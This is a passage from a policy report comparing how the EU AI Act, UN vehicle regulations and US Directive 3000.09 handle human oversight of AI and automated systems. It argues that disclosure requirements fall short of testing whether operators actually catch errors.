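Meeting one of these demands may not meet the others. Suppose a law covered the unmanned vehicle whose route planner misjudges flooded ground. It could require the manufacturer to mention this in the manual, but operators might never read it. It could require operators to understand the problem, which an examiner could check with a quiz, but an operator who passes might still let the vehicle drive into a ford. It could also require a trial on wet and dry routes to count how many bad routes operators reject and how many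 good ones they reject by mistake.

### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems. These include AI for hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, the *deployer*.

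Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer clear instructions for use. They must cover the system's purpose, the accuracy to expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. The instructions for an X-ray AI might state that it finds 94 per cent of collapsed lungs, but only 80 per cent on images from portable machines. The separate figure for portable machines is more useful than an average because a doctor can recognise a portable image. However, Article 13 only requires the provider to inform the hospital, not the doctor using the system.

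Article 14 deals with the people who supervise the system. The provider must design it so that they can oversee it effectively, and must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capabilities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
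- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, the deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together these articles require much more than a manual. A stop button that leaves the system in a safe state, for example, is useful even to someone who has not read the instructions. But requiring that people be able to override an output is weaker than requiring evidence that they override the incorrect ones. Similarly, making people aware of automation bias may not achieve much on its own. In the unmanned vehicle task, a message telling people to check the display carefully did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

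The Act requires testing, but mainly of the system itself, such as its accuracy and robustness. Providers must also document an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. A careful provider might run a trial with users for this assessment, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

Its most specific safeguard concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This procedure doesn't guarantee a correct result, because two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake.

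Technical standards could make the requirements stricter. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the standards will set out how providers can comply, and that the law will presume that providers who follow them are compliant. How strict the requirements become will therefore depend largely on whether the standards call for trials with users or just for documents.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. Stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 13 and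 14 and the deployer's duties. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but this duty does not specify a level that staff have to reach.

Even when they apply, Articles 13 and 14 will not cover many of the operators in the experiments. The Act excludes purely military systems, and an ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Cars, aircraft and marine equipment have their own EU safety laws, so the articles do not apply to them directly. The 2026 amendment treats machinery in a similar way. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission can instead add AI requirements under the existing machinery rules.

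### United Nations rules for cars

Many countries, including EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan, approve new car models under United Nations regulations. The United States does not use this system.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance, where the driver must supervise constantly. It requires manufacturers to give drivers accessible information about how the system works, its limits and the driver's role. It also prohibits them from describing the system in ways that mislead customers about its abilities, which is relevant to the complaint about names such as "Full Self-Driving".

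The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and to give increasingly insistent warnings if not. The first warning must come within about five seconds of the driver looking away from the road. On the Swedish test track, drivers had about three seconds to respond once the vehicle ahead swerved, so someone could have looked away for all of that time without a warning. Attention monitoring also cannot detect whether a driver understands what is ahead. About 10 of the 16 trained drivers who crashed on the track had not looked away in the last five seconds.

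UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 automated lane keeping, now at speeds up to 130 kilometres per hour. The driver may stop supervising, so the dashboard shows the most important information during the drive. The car has to show whether the system is active or has failed, and issue a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) when the driver must take back control. It also has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive, using signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. It must switch off any entertainment on its built-in screens when it issues a takeover request.

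The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop itself, though normally it may not begin stopping until ten seconds after the request. At top speed, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. This arrangement depends less on a well-informed driver than Level 2 does, because a driver's failure to respond does not automatically cause a crash. But the car will not issue a request for an obstacle that its sensors have missed.

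Approval tests under both regulations mainly assess the car, for example whether it detects an inattentive driver and gives the right warning. Neither regulation sets a minimum share of ordinary drivers who must avoid an obstacle or take over safely. Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to monitor and report safety problems after sale, which could reveal that drivers are failing to step in, but only after it has happened on the road.

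### Weapons under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the American military's policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence. It requires such weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The directive also does not require a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which did not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

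The directive sets stricter requirements than the AI Act for what operators must know. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have had training and must periodically review that training to ensure that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to fool it.

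The directive also comes closest to requiring a test of performance. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify that the interface and training have been shown to allow operators to exercise appropriate judgment. The demonstration could include presenting operators with wrong targets and counting how many they reject, but the directive doesn't require this or set a pass mark. Because its definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between person and machine, a realistic test should count an attack on the wrong target as a failure of the weapon, even if operators allowed it.

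However, this senior review does not cover purely semi-autonomous weapons, which are among those that depend most on an operator's veto. They attack only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds and ranks the candidates. Operators who approve the software's suggestions do much the same task as the students who accepted or rejected a recommended vehicle. Just Security gives Anduril's Altius drones as an example of such weapons. The drones can recognise and track targets themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

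The exemptions from senior review also cover some supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks by intercepting things such as missiles. By definition, operators can stop the weapon's attack before it does unacceptable damage, but they may have only seconds to do so when the target is an incoming missile. A timed trial could check whether that is enough time. These weapons must still meet the general requirements for testing and training. For weapons that are not exempt, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

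On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for AI that people can monitor and correct, and for training in what AI can and cannot do. In a letter, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the short deadline allowed enough analysis of the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not seem to have published it by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

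| Rule | Information supplied? | Understanding required? | Error-catching tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, by provider to deployer | Provider must make it possible | No explicit requirement |
| UN Regulation No. 171 (Level 2) | Yes, to drivers | No check of what drivers understand | No required success rate |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (Level 3) | Yes, mainly during the drive | No check of what drivers understand | No required success rate |
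| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, through interface and training | Yes, through training | Demonstration of judgment for some weapons, with no pass mark |

### Is supplying information enough?

Disclosure is worth requiring even if it does not help anyone catch an error in the moment, partly because it helps operators train for a system's failures. Boeing had not told airlines about MCAS, so the airlines had no reason to have pilots practise for its failure.

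Disclosing a system's limits also helps buyers avoid a bad match. Suppose one diagnostic AI is right 95 per cent of the time for adults and 70 per cent for children, and another is right 88 per cent of the time for both. If nine in ten patients in the published tests were adults, the first will have the better average, at 92.5 per cent, but a children's hospital should prefer the second. A hospital that learns this before it buys avoids the first system's extra errors on children without relying on doctors to catch them.

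Disclosure also helps settle who is responsible after an accident. If the provider has written down the system's limits, a court can more easily tell whether the provider concealed a weakness or the hospital used the system where it was known to fail. Article 13 covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones, so a provider cannot avoid the duty to disclose by not looking for problems.

However, none of this shows that the person in charge can act on the information. Participants in the heart-sound study had read accuracy figures and a description of the training data, much as Article 13 would require, but most still did not notice that their AI was failing. For their judgement to protect patients, doctors need knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene, and instructions can supply only the knowledge.

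Disclosure can make matters worse if it replaces a repair. Once a warning is in the manual, the manufacturer can blame the operator for ignoring it, however little time the operator had. A simulator trial with ordinary crews might have revealed that the procedure in Boeing's notice about MCAS could fail at high speed, as it did on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

A useful trial can be fairly small. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that at least 95 per cent of drivers would avoid an obstacle that their car has missed. If the true figure were 95 per cent, the chance that 59 randomly chosen drivers would all succeed would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, and if the true figure were lower, the chance would be too. If all 59 succeed, the regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the car meets the standard. The largest of the Swedish experiments had 60 drivers, and 16 of them crashed.

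The trial would also have to count needless overrides, or an operator could pass by rejecting everything. A good result would not prove that people will do as well at work. Participants who know they are in a test may be more alert, and they probably meet more errors in an hour than they would in a month on the job. A provider cannot run a trial in every hospital that buys its product, but it could test a representative group of doctors before sale. Hospitals could then plant occasional known errors to see whether their own staff catch them, with safeguards to keep those errors from reaching patients. The standards for the AI Act could still include both requirements, since providers do not have to comply with Article 14 until December 2027 at the earliest.
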